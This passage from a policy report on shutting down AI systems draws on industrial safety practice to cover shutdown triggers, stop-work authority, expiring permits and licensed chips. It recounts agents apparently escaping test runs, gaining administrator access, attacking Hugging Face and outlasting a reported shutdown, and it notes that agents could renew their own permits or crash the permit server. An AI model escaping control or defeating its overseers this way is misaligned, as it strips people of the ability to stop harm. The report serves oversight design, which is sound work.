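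Perez explains that in a chemical plant, technical standards and operating licences fix the shutdown thresholds in advance, and sensors trip the shutdown valves when a measurement crosses one. With AI agents, the company largely judges for itself whether the evidence justifies a shutdown. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) similarly criticises frontier safety frameworks because they generally set thresholds without specifying the tests that would detect a breach. At the time, only xAI had named its tests, and it had not decided which scores would prompt a response. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends two thresholds with a wide gap between them, so that staff must report a capability well before it is dangerous enough to halt development.

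An observable trigger might have changed what happened at OpenAI. A rule requiring staff to end any test run in which agents reached the internet without permission would have applied in late May 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on that allegation, but with a written trigger, ignoring such a sign would have broken a company rule.

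A trigger should require a stop when staff can check the condition quickly, the condition seldom has an innocent cause, and stopping does little harm. Perez describes an example from the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book. When a train stalled, its guard walked back and laid small explosive charges on the rail. The driver of any train that set one off had to stop, whether or not he knew what was wrong ahead, and could then proceed cautiously.

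A required stop also prevents staff from explaining an alarm away. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar fault during a toxic release that killed four workers. OpenAI's on-call staff had a similarly reassuring explanation for the network scanning of 27 June.

Where the evidence is ambiguous, or a halt would itself hurt people, a trigger should only permit a stop. A company that runs both internal tests and a public service might write its triggers like this:

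| What staff observe | Internal test run | Public service |
|---|---|---|
| An agent connects to an outside address that its task does not allow | Must stop the run | Must cut off that agent |
| An agent uses a password that nobody gave it | Must stop the run | Must cut off that agent |
| Logs are missing or altered | Must stop the run | May suspend the affected part |
| An agent makes five blocked attempts in an hour to exceed its permissions | Must stop the run | May cut off that agent |
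| Another company reports an attack from the company's addresses | Must stop every run that could be the source | May suspend the affected part |
| An agent in a hacking test scans a network | May stop the run, and must report it | Does not arise |
| A model scores above a danger threshold in testing | Must report it | Must report it |

The trigger that counts blocked attempts is meant to catch agents that drift from their task in small steps. The numbers would need adjusting with experience. Even a clear requirement does not guarantee action. Pilots, for example, rarely abandon an unstable landing approach, although their rules require it.

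### A short stop for the people closest to the system

Federal regulations (eCFR) require operators of American offshore oil and gas facilities to give all personnel stop-work authority, which is both the authority and the responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent danger. An imminent danger is any condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives a stop-work instruction must obey immediately, and the person in charge of the job makes sure it stops safely. Work resumes only when the person with "ultimate work authority" over the facility decides that the danger is absent or has passed, and that decision must be recorded in writing. The provisions date from 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

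California gives refinery workers less power. They may only recommend a full or partial shutdown to the qualified operator in charge, who may order one. The California Department of Industrial Relations rule also lets any employee, including a contractor's, refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious harm. The refinery must document both the recommendations and the shutdowns, so an operator who rejects a warning cannot easily deny having received it.

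The difference makes sense because an offshore worker usually halts one job, while a refinery unit holds hot, pressurised material that an abrupt shutdown can release. An AI company could safely give any engineer the offshore worker's power to halt a test run. The refinery rule is more suitable for a model that hospitals rely on, with the duty officer in the operator's place.

Hastings-Woodhouse sets out a fuller procedure for a hypothetical project in which the US government has taken over the development of AGI. It covers training runs, but would also work for agents under test:

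1. A member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger calls for a halt, however junior they are.
2. A designated contact carries out the halt without needing anyone else's consent. Senior staff take turns in this post, and whoever holds it stays away from the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
3. Within an hour or so, the person who called for the halt justifies it in writing to the compliance and risk monitoring teams.
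4. If the threat seems credible, the case goes to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours.
5. The board decides whether to extend the halt or resume training, unless someone has resolved the concern at a lower level.

The president could also order a halt through the same contact. For security, the data centres would have no outside network connection, so nobody could switch them off remotely.

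This form of temporary stop has two weaknesses. A halt depends on one person being awake, because the contact is the "sole intermediary", so the post needs a deputy. An unapproved halt could also expire before anyone senior has seen the evidence. A company could avoid this by starting the time limit only when a senior person acknowledges the halt.

### Whether staff would stop too often

Letting many employees stop a system could lead to frequent false stops. By the earlier calculation, if thirty people hold this authority, a harmless alert leads to a false stop almost half the time. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that someone might also sabotage the project while claiming to be worried about safety. Staff could instead submit requests for the compliance team to review quickly, but this might be too slow if a model escaped control within minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse considers that scenario speculative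 but hard to rule out, and thinks requiring senior approval after an hour would reduce the risk of sabotage.

The best-known figures on how often workers use such a power come from car factories. The BBC reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord beside the production line 2,000 times a week. Workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week, and the article attributed this to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. The frequent pulls did not make Toyota's cars worse, and the article credited the cars' reliability to the workers' care.

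But the 2,000 pulls do not necessarily cause 2,000 stops. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the cord halts production automatically, whereas Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) describes a system in which a pull summons a team leader while the line keeps moving. The line stops at a fixed point only if the leader has not solved the problem by then. An AI company could copy this for ambiguous alerts. Any engineer could summon the duty officer, and the run would freeze after ten minutes unless the officer cleared the alert. Many people could then raise the alarm without each being able to cause a false stop.

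Elsewhere, the usual problem is that workers stop work too rarely. The RAD Group, a consultancy, surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries in 2010, many of them in oil and gas, and found that by their own account they intervened in only 39% of unsafe operations. Speakers at a National Academies workshop on offshore safety had differing impressions. One said that workers who lack confidence tend to stop and call the office, while another said that employees in the Gulf of Mexico tend not to question authority.

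Some passengers abuse emergency alarms. Perez cites a British train operator that counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Employees have less opportunity to misuse a stop unnoticed, because the company can record who ordered it.

Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, watched people make these decisions instead of asking about them afterwards. Over three months, Havinga went out with six repair crews at a water utility. The crews stopped jobs often and without fuss, usually by handing them to another crew. They saw this as finding the best way to get the job done, not as a safety decision. Written procedures sometimes led them to consider stopping but were seldom enough reason to stop, because the next crew would probably face the same obstacle.

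Havinga and colleagues therefore doubt that stop-work policies and assertiveness training are the best support. They suggest giving workers another way to complete the job, one that workers can arrange themselves. At an AI company, an engineer might move a suspicious test run into a more tightly sealed environment or hand it to the security team, which would be easier than cancelling a colleague's experiment. The study covered only six crews at one utility, but the idea would take little effort to try.

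None of these figures comes from an AI company, so the rate of false stops at AI companies is a guess. A company could log every stop and review the total each quarter. If alerts kept arriving but staff stopped nothing that quarter, managers should ask whether staff are afraid to act.

### Stand-ins and a time limit

The offshore regulations require an operator to define who is in charge "at all times". Everyone must know who that is, including when the responsibility passes to someone else. If several rigs or platforms work together, one person must have authority over all of them. On the Deepwater Horizon, the captain asked another manager for permission he did not need.

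For an AI company, the equivalent is a duty officer and a named deputy on every shift. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours each, and covering both takes at least nine, before allowing for holidays and illness. A leading developer can afford that. A smaller company could keep the deputy on call at home overnight and accept a slower response.

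Authority should also pass to others after a set time. If the duty officer has not decided within five minutes of a serious alert, the deputy may order a stop, and after ten minutes any engineer on call may. The clock should run until somebody orders a stop or records a reason for not ordering one. Answering the page should not stop the clock, because a person can spend hours investigating while the agents keep running.

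Alerting everyone on the list at once also saves time. The US government has used a similar system, called CRITIC, for urgent intelligence since 1959. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. According to a 1979 description, the National Security Agency delivered each message to all its recipients simultaneously. In a company, the duty officer would still have the first right to decide, but the deputy would already know the facts.

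The first stop should not require a quorum, because absent people could then block it. A committee can meet later to decide whether to extend the stop. Whoever raised the alarm should hear promptly that somebody is dealing with it. In 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled London Underground train pulled the alarm and saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. An engineer who hears nothing may also improvise, perhaps by cutting the power and destroying the logs in the process.

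Whoever can stop a model needs independence more than seniority. A deputy whose bonus depends on the experiment is therefore a poor substitute for an independent duty officer. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, Adobe's head of AI governance suggests asking who has the authority to stop a model, whether they know it is their job, and whether they have the standing to do it when it conflicts with a colleague's plans. Adobe names an owner for each AI system, and its steering committee reports to the trust and security organisation instead of the product team. The article gives no example of anyone at Adobe using this arrangement to stop a model, but the principle of independence is sound.

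### Protection from retaliation

People are unlikely to use a power that could get them fired. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for stopping work. The article advises employers to thank anyone who stops work and to investigate every stop.

The offshore rule requires that workers be able to stop work "without fear of reprisal". AI law mostly protects reporting. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It might protect an engineer who told the state about an escaped agent, but an engineer who halted the agent and turned out to be wrong could not safely rely on it.

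Federal law has similar gaps. Since 2013, it has protected employees of government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse points out that this may be hard to prove for AI, where experts disagree about how likely a disaster is. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out makes a catastrophe less likely. The federal right to refuse dangerous work, which the Supreme Court recognised in Whirlpool v. Marshall in 1980, is no substitute, because it lets employees stop only their own work.

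Havinga and colleagues note that stop-work policies often create a duty to stop, which gives managers a way to blame workers after an accident. A fair rule would protect anyone who acted in good faith, whether they stopped the system unnecessarily or left it running.

A dispute at OpenAI has made these questions more pressing. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later the three published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) lists OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee among the letter's addressees.

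OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three researchers believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three also feared that the way OpenAI handled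 the dismissals had discouraged their former colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone for leaking secrets, and neither account describes any of the three trying to shut down a system. But an engineer deciding whether to call an evaluator about a worrying test run can't tell which account is right either, and may stay quiet.

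Companies can reduce that uncertainty by writing down what staff may tell outside evaluators. They could also require a board committee to approve the dismissal of anyone who has ordered a stop in the past year. For less urgent disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a procedure like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. Ideally, the panel members come from outside the employee's chain of command. A representative can present the case so that the employee stays anonymous, and the employee can appeal.

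### Drills

Offshore operators must test their emergency plans with regular drills based on realistic scenarios, then analyse each drill and correct any weaknesses they find. The State Department holds regular exercises with the CRITIC system, in which staff aim to deliver a simulated warning in under ten minutes.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind report no comparable shutdown drills in their frameworks. The closest public example of a timed shutdown is Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable on 12 June, which took about four and a half hours after the government's letter arrived. Anthropic may have spent some of that time on legal advice and calls with officials, so the figure is a poor guide to how fast it could act in an emergency. A drill should time the decision and the technical work separately.

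| What to rehearse | What to time | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| An unannounced alert at five on a Sunday morning | From the alert to a decision | Nobody decides within the limit |
| A duty officer who does not answer | From the alert to the deputy taking over | The deputy waits for permission |
| A senior manager who objects to the stop | From the objection to the order | Staff wait for the manager to agree |
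| Logs that falsely show nothing wrong | From the alert to a check of a separate source | Staff accept the logs as proof of safety |
| A complete halt of a real test run | From the order to the end of the last process | Something is still running after staff report it stopped |
| A false alarm | From the order to the decision to resume | A manager reprimands the person who raised it |

The company should base its time limits on how fast the harm could grow. OpenAI's agents did serious damage within hours of the July alert, so a limit of 15 minutes for stopping a test run seems reasonable. Staff can practise on real test runs with little disruption. For a public service, they could practise by halting a copy of the system or a small share of its traffic, so that customers barely notice.

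During the drill, someone from outside the team should check that everything has stopped. OpenAI would have failed this check in July, when it found a version still running days after reporting that the whole family of models had been shut down.

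## Systems that stop when nobody acts

Duty officers, deputies and drills all depend on someone being awake and willing to decide. A company can also arrange for a system to stop by itself. A threshold stop halts the system when a measurement crosses a limit, but it does nothing if the sensor fails. A dead-man design halts the system whenever an expected signal doesn't arrive, including when the monitoring itself breaks down.

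### Stops that fire at a limit

American stock exchanges use threshold stops known as circuit breakers. According to the securities regulator's guide for investors, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, the exchanges compare the S&P 500 share index with its closing level the day before. A fall of 7% or 13% halts trading across the market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. After 3:25 p.m. only the 20% limit applies, presumably because the markets close at 4 p.m. Trading in a single stock pauses for five minutes if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its average for the previous five minutes. JD Supra notes that a market-wide halt took effect on 9 March 2020.

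Stock exchanges set in advance the percentage falls that halt trading, so nobody has to judge on the day whether a fall is serious. The authority therefore belongs to whoever writes the rule. An AI company could do the same by automatically suspending any agent that contacts more than a set number of outside addresses in an hour.

But the S&P 500 is a single public number, and no single number shows that an agent has become dangerous. Attackers can also target the program that compares the measurement with the limit. In 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. Perez writes that they found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

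### Stops that fire on silence

The driver of a Tangara train in Sydney has to keep a foot pedal in its middle position or hold a handle twisted. If the driver does neither, the train loses power and the emergency brakes come on.

The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book applied the same principle to its warning charges. A driver who got no further signal after the explosion had to treat the silence as a danger signal. Chemical plants commonly design their automatic shutdown so that a loss of power or signal sends the process to its safe state. A cut cable therefore stops the plant instead of disabling its protection. Perez notes that this is industry practice, not a requirement of the technical standard.

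For AI, the main advantage of requiring regular renewal is that nobody has to find a system to stop it. When OpenAI shut down the models behind the Hugging Face attack, it overlooked one version, which would have stopped by itself if it had needed renewal.

Dead-man devices can fail too. On 31 January 2003, a Tangara train overturned on a curve near Waterfall, south of Sydney, at about 117 km/h, killing the driver and six passengers. An official inquiry, summarised by Research Data Australia, found that the driver had gone into cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs had held the dead-man pedal in position.

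The railway had known of the fault for 14 years. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, an instructor reported in November 1988 that the weight of his own legs could hold the pedal down. The manufacturer later calculated that only a driver heavier than 115 kg could do this, and the driver at Waterfall weighed about 118 kg. Investigators also learned that some drivers wedged a flag under the desk to hold the pedal down. They found matching wear marks in all 29 cars they sampled, though maintenance staff may have made some of the marks.

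Other safeguards, including the railway's medical checks, were based on the assumption that the dead-man system could not fail. An AI company might make the same mistake by cutting night staff because its agents' permissions expire.

### Perimeter and the choice of default

A dead-man design makes a system safer only if its default action is the safe one. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which Western writers call Dead Hand, used a loss of contact to permit a nuclear attack. The journalist Nicholas Thompson described how it worked in a radio interview carried by KPBS (2009):

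1. In a crisis, somebody at the defence ministry switches the system on.
2. It looks for evidence that a nuclear weapon has hit the country.
3. If it finds such evidence, it tests its communication lines to the ministry.
4. If the lines work, it shuts off. If they are dead, a junior officer in a bunker gains the power to launch.

Accounts differ on whether a person remained in the launch chain. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces, described a fully automatic launch and said the system was off except in a crisis. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) reports that a Russian commander confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter still existed, but that its capabilities remain unknown. Analysts at RAND treat a false alarm from Perimeter as one of three main routes to an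 accidental nuclear war.

A broken communication line shuts down a chemical plant, but under Perimeter, the Soviet nuclear retaliation system, it could help to start a nuclear strike. The two systems use much the same mechanism, so anyone designing such a system should first decide what it does by default.

Thompson nevertheless thinks Perimeter made the world safer. Soviet leaders who saw a doubtful radar warning could wait, because retaliation would follow even if they died. An expiring permission similarly eases the pressure on an AI company's duty officer, who can investigate a doubtful alert knowing that the agents will stop within the hour unless someone renews the permission.

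### Permissions that expire

An agent can do little without credentials, the passwords and keys that give it access to tools and to the model itself. Companies already issue many credentials that expire after a set time, though software usually renews them without asking anyone. A company could turn them into a dead-man design like this:

1. A named person approves a run, and a permit server issues a permit valid for one hour.
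2. Every tool, and the server running the model, checks the permit before answering a request.
3. Before the hour ends, the named person looks at what the agents have done and renews the permit.
4. If nobody renews it, the tools and the model stop answering.

The permit server has to be out of the agents' reach, because agents that gain administrator access, as OpenAI's did, could otherwise renew their own permission. The check also has to cover every route the agents might use, since a tool that doesn't check for a permit will keep working after the permit expires.

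Under those conditions, an expiring permit could have shortened the July incident, in which responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. If each hourly renewal had required that no severe alert be open, the agents would have lost their tools within an hour of the alert, even if everyone had been asleep.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Permits of this kind work only if the machine's owner wants them to, so researchers have proposed building the check into AI chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested an "operating license" that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. A security module on the chip would stop it from working without a current license. The main purpose was to make smuggled chips useless.

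In April 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed a broader system that would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. This "guarantee processor" would need an update at a regular, adjustable interval, such as every three months, and would block the chip if the update did not arrive. Opening the case would erase the secret keys inside and could disable the chip for good.

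The most detailed off-switch design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It would scatter thousands of small circuits, or security blocks, across each chip. Each block works independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
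3. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits and, if it is genuine, increases the allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the part of the chip it controls.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. The large number of blocks protects against physical tampering, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Petrie chose a dead-man design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place.

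| Mechanism | Position |
|---|---|
| Passwords and keys that expire | In wide use, normally with automatic renewal |
| Security modules on AI chips | On sale, but not designed to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the chip in hand |
| Operating licences for hardware | In some commercial use, but AI chips lack parts of what CNAS proposed |
| Guarantee processor in a sealed case | Proposal |
| Thousands of security blocks on one chip | Published design |

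The closest thing to a working example is a November 2023 demonstration in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the company Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, according to CNAS (2024). It showed that the cryptography works on an ordinary processor, but not that it would withstand physical tampering by an owner with laboratory equipment. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls guarantee processors "conceptual" and recommends pursuing simpler offline licences in parallel. Petrie expects such chips to take years to displace older ones, even after manufacturers start selling them.

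Congress has considered a more modest measure, the Chip Security Act. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it would require security mechanisms on advanced chips before export, possibly including periodic check-ins with a server to verify each chip's location. A location check can expose a smuggled chip, but the chip keeps running unless something else stops it.

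The proposed licences also last too long for most emergencies. Petrie's would last for days, whereas OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's servers within hours. Licensed chips would be more useful against a company that defied a shutdown order for weeks, or a system that nobody could locate.

### How many missed renewals to allow

Renewals sometimes fail by accident, for instance because a message gets lost. If a permit needs renewing every hour and each renewal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of accidental failure, a system that stops at the first missed renewal will have about nine false stops over the 8,760 hours in a year.

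A company could wait for several missed approvals in a row before stopping the system. If failures are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion, so false stops almost disappear. But the system can then run for up to three hours after anyone last approved it.

| Rule | Longest run after the last renewal | False stops, if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly, stop at the first miss | 1 hour | About 9 a year |
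| Hourly, stop at the second in a row | 2 hours | About one in 114 years |
| Hourly, stop at the third in a row | 3 hours | About one in 114,000 years |
| Every ten minutes, stop at the third in a row | 30 minutes | About one in 19,000 years |

Renewing more often and tolerating a few misses is less reliable than it looks, because failures are rarely independent. Suppose the permit server breaks down once a year for four hours. Every renewal in that period fails, so the three-miss rule produces a false stop every year instead of every 114,000 years. The ten-minute rule does worse, because a half-hour outage is enough to trigger a stop. The problem could easily go unnoticed beforehand, because four missed renewals in a year is fewer than one in 2,000, which would look like an excellent average failure rate.

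If one server issues permits for everything the company runs, everything stops when that server stops issuing them. Chips that need licences could stop across a whole country in the same way. Petrie's long licences are meant to leave time to restore communications, by satellite if necessary or by carrying storage devices to the data centre. Anyone who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips, so he recommends keeping backups in several places.

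Letting systems carry on whenever the permit server is known to be down would reward sabotage, because an agent could free itself from the need for permission by crashing the server. OpenAI's agents knocked an internal service offline in early July, apparently without any such incentive.

A second route for renewals works better. If either of two servers can renew the permit, and each independently fails one time in a thousand, both fail together one time in a million. Stopping at the first missed hour would then cause a false stop about once in 114 years, and the system could never run for more than an hour without approval. The false-stop rate is this low only if the servers don't share a power supply, a network or a software update. A second server also gives an attacker another place to try forging a renewal.

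### Whoever renews holds the authority

The person who grants renewals in a dead-man design is a trigger holder, because they can stop the system by doing nothing. This helps when the problem is absence or indecision. A chief executive can delay an ordinary shutdown by not answering the phone, but a dead-man system stops if nobody renews it.

Stopping by default helps much less when the person in charge wants to continue. OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised against stopping the run on 27 June, would presumably have renewed its permit. A manager who can order a subordinate to renew the permit, or give the job to somebody more willing, has the real authority.

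The chip proposals mostly leave open who decides. Petrie puts that question outside the scope of his paper, though he mentions national regulators and the parties to an international agreement. Petrie and colleagues allow for anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. The choice determines what the mechanism is for. An owner who licenses its own chips is protected against theft, but no one else can use the licence to stop the owner. A regulator that licensed every chip could halt a company by falling behind with renewals, without issuing an order or giving a reason. The company would then have nothing in writing to dispute, whereas Anthropic had a letter in June 2026.

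Requiring more people to approve a renewal makes a shutdown easier, whereas requiring more people to approve a shutdown makes it harder. If two people must both approve a renewal, either can stop the system by refusing, but if either can renew alone, the system stops only when both refuse. If each person recognises 80% of real emergencies, as assumed earlier, requiring both to renew stops the system in 96% of them, and letting either renew stops it in 64%. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to use the signing keys together, so that a thief cannot use them alone. However, each extra signature required adds another person whose absence can halt the chips.

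The other danger is that renewal becomes routine. Hourly renewal means 168 approvals a week, nearly all for systems that are behaving normally. Perez notes that people become less vigilant when they watch a process that rarely needs them to act. Sooner or later an engineer will write a script that renews the permit, for much the same reason that train drivers wedged a flag against the pedal.

Some trains have a vigilance control, which brakes the train if the driver neither performs a driving task nor acknowledges a warning within a set time. A study for the inquiry into the Waterfall train accident concluded that a vigilance control would have prevented it. But investigators cautioned that a train on another stretch of line could reach a dangerous speed before the warning cycle finished. An AI company could similarly ask the person renewing a permit a question they can answer only by looking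 at the run, such as which outside addresses the agents have contacted, and have a separate program check the answer.

The company could also ask people to renew the permit less often. Software might renew it every ten minutes as long as the monitoring is working and no severe alert is open, while a person renews it once per eight-hour shift after reading a summary. The software would catch a failed monitor or an ignored alarm, but it would miss dangers that nobody had thought to measure. Only the person's renewal involves judgement, and it is more likely to stay deliberate at about 1,100 renewals a year than at the 8,760 required by hourly renewal. The company can test this in a drill by putting an obvious warning in the summary and seeing whether the person renews anyway.

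### When a sudden halt does harm

Nine false stops a year would be a nuisance in a test laboratory, but in a hospital that uses an agent to schedule operations or check prescriptions, each one could hurt a patient. The risk is greater with a dead-man design than with an ordinary shutdown, because the system halts when nobody intended it to and perhaps when nobody is there to help.

Some systems also need power to stay safe. In July 2013 a railway engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes, so it relied partly on its air brakes. The locomotive caught fire that night. Following the railway's instructions, firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers. No other engine was running to supply the brakes with air, so the pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. The firefighters'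 actions would have been harmless if the brakes had been the kind that lock when the air runs out.

Public services should therefore default to a milder measure than an immediate halt, where that is safe. Machinery standards already distinguish between cutting power immediately and a controlled stop. For a hospital's agent, the company could page the duty officer and the deputy ten minutes before a permit expires. After the first missed renewal, the agent would take on no new tasks and lose the power to change records. After the second, staff would switch to a manual procedure or an older model that they had practised using. After the third, the agent would stop.

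These steps also give a dangerous agent more time, so the duty officer must still be able to halt it immediately. No patient depends on an internal test run, so it can stop at the first miss.

The chip designs do not allow such gradations. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts whatever it is running. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models or approved workloads. Until then, a lapsed licence would stop a hospital's system along with an attacker's if both ran on the same chips.

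## Preventing misuse of the shutdown power

Anyone who can stop an AI system, whether by giving an order or by withholding a renewal, can also do it for a bad reason:

- A government could halt a company's models to punish it for criticism, or to make it accept a contract.
- An executive could cut off a competitor that relies on the company's model and call it an emergency.
- A supplier could threaten to disable a model in the middle of a customer's work to win a dispute.
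- An employee with a grievance could take down a colleague's project or a public service.
- An outsider with stolen credentials could stop a system for ransom. An AI agent that got hold of the same credentials could stop the programs monitoring it.

People can also misuse their position by blocking a justified shutdown. An executive may do this to protect a profitable product, or a government may forbid a supplier from halting a model that the country's army is using. A blocked shutdown is harder to notice than an unjustified one because the system keeps running.

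### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) each accused the other of wanting too much control over an AI system already in use. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the department now wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two because it did not think Claude was reliable enough for either purpose.

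According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential to national security and would also have been a way to keep a model running against its supplier's judgement.

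After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, giving some of them six months to phase out Claude. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. A government lawyer later conceded in court that this announcement had "absolutely no legal effect at all". Two letters Anthropic received on 4 March made the designation official under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. One of the laws concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. No American company had received the designation before.

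Claude kept running for other customers, and the department gave itself months to remove it, so this was not an emergency shutdown. But judges still had to decide whether officials had used a national security power honestly, as they would with a shutdown order.

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation. Her March order, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, sets out the legal test. A company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

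Lin inferred the motive from what officials wrote and did. In his risk memo, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Officials later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She wrote that if the department only wanted control of its own operations, it could have stopped using Claude, which everyone agreed it was free to do.

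### Whether Anthropic could have switched Claude off

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. A supplier with that ability would have great power over an army. But Anthropic submitted evidence that once a model is on the department's systems, the company cannot access, alter or shut it down, or see what users ask it. Installing a new version means replacing the whole model, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version first. The government did not rebut this, and in March its lawyer said he knew of no way for Anthropic to change a model without the department's consent.

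By the summer the government's argument had changed. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, describes a hearing on 30 July where the government's lawyers said Anthropic might hide a new restriction in a future version before delivering it. They argued that the department cannot take a model apart to check it, as it can a rifle. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the change of argument showed the original one was a pretext.

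The worry about future versions is reasonable. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although nobody showed that Anthropic had intended this. But the same worry applies to every developer of such models. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other developers', so its remaining objection was its distrust of the company.

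Two of the three judges on a federal appeals court panel in Washington found that sufficient and upheld the designation under the second law on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold or alter access creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

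That argument is sound when the supplier runs the model on its own servers, and it applies to a hospital as much as to an army. A customer can protect itself by running the model on machines the supplier cannot reach, as the department did. But then only the customer can shut the model down, and a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault has to ask the customer to do it.

Lin permanently blocked one designation, but under the other the department may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to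 agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Narrow orders and written reasons

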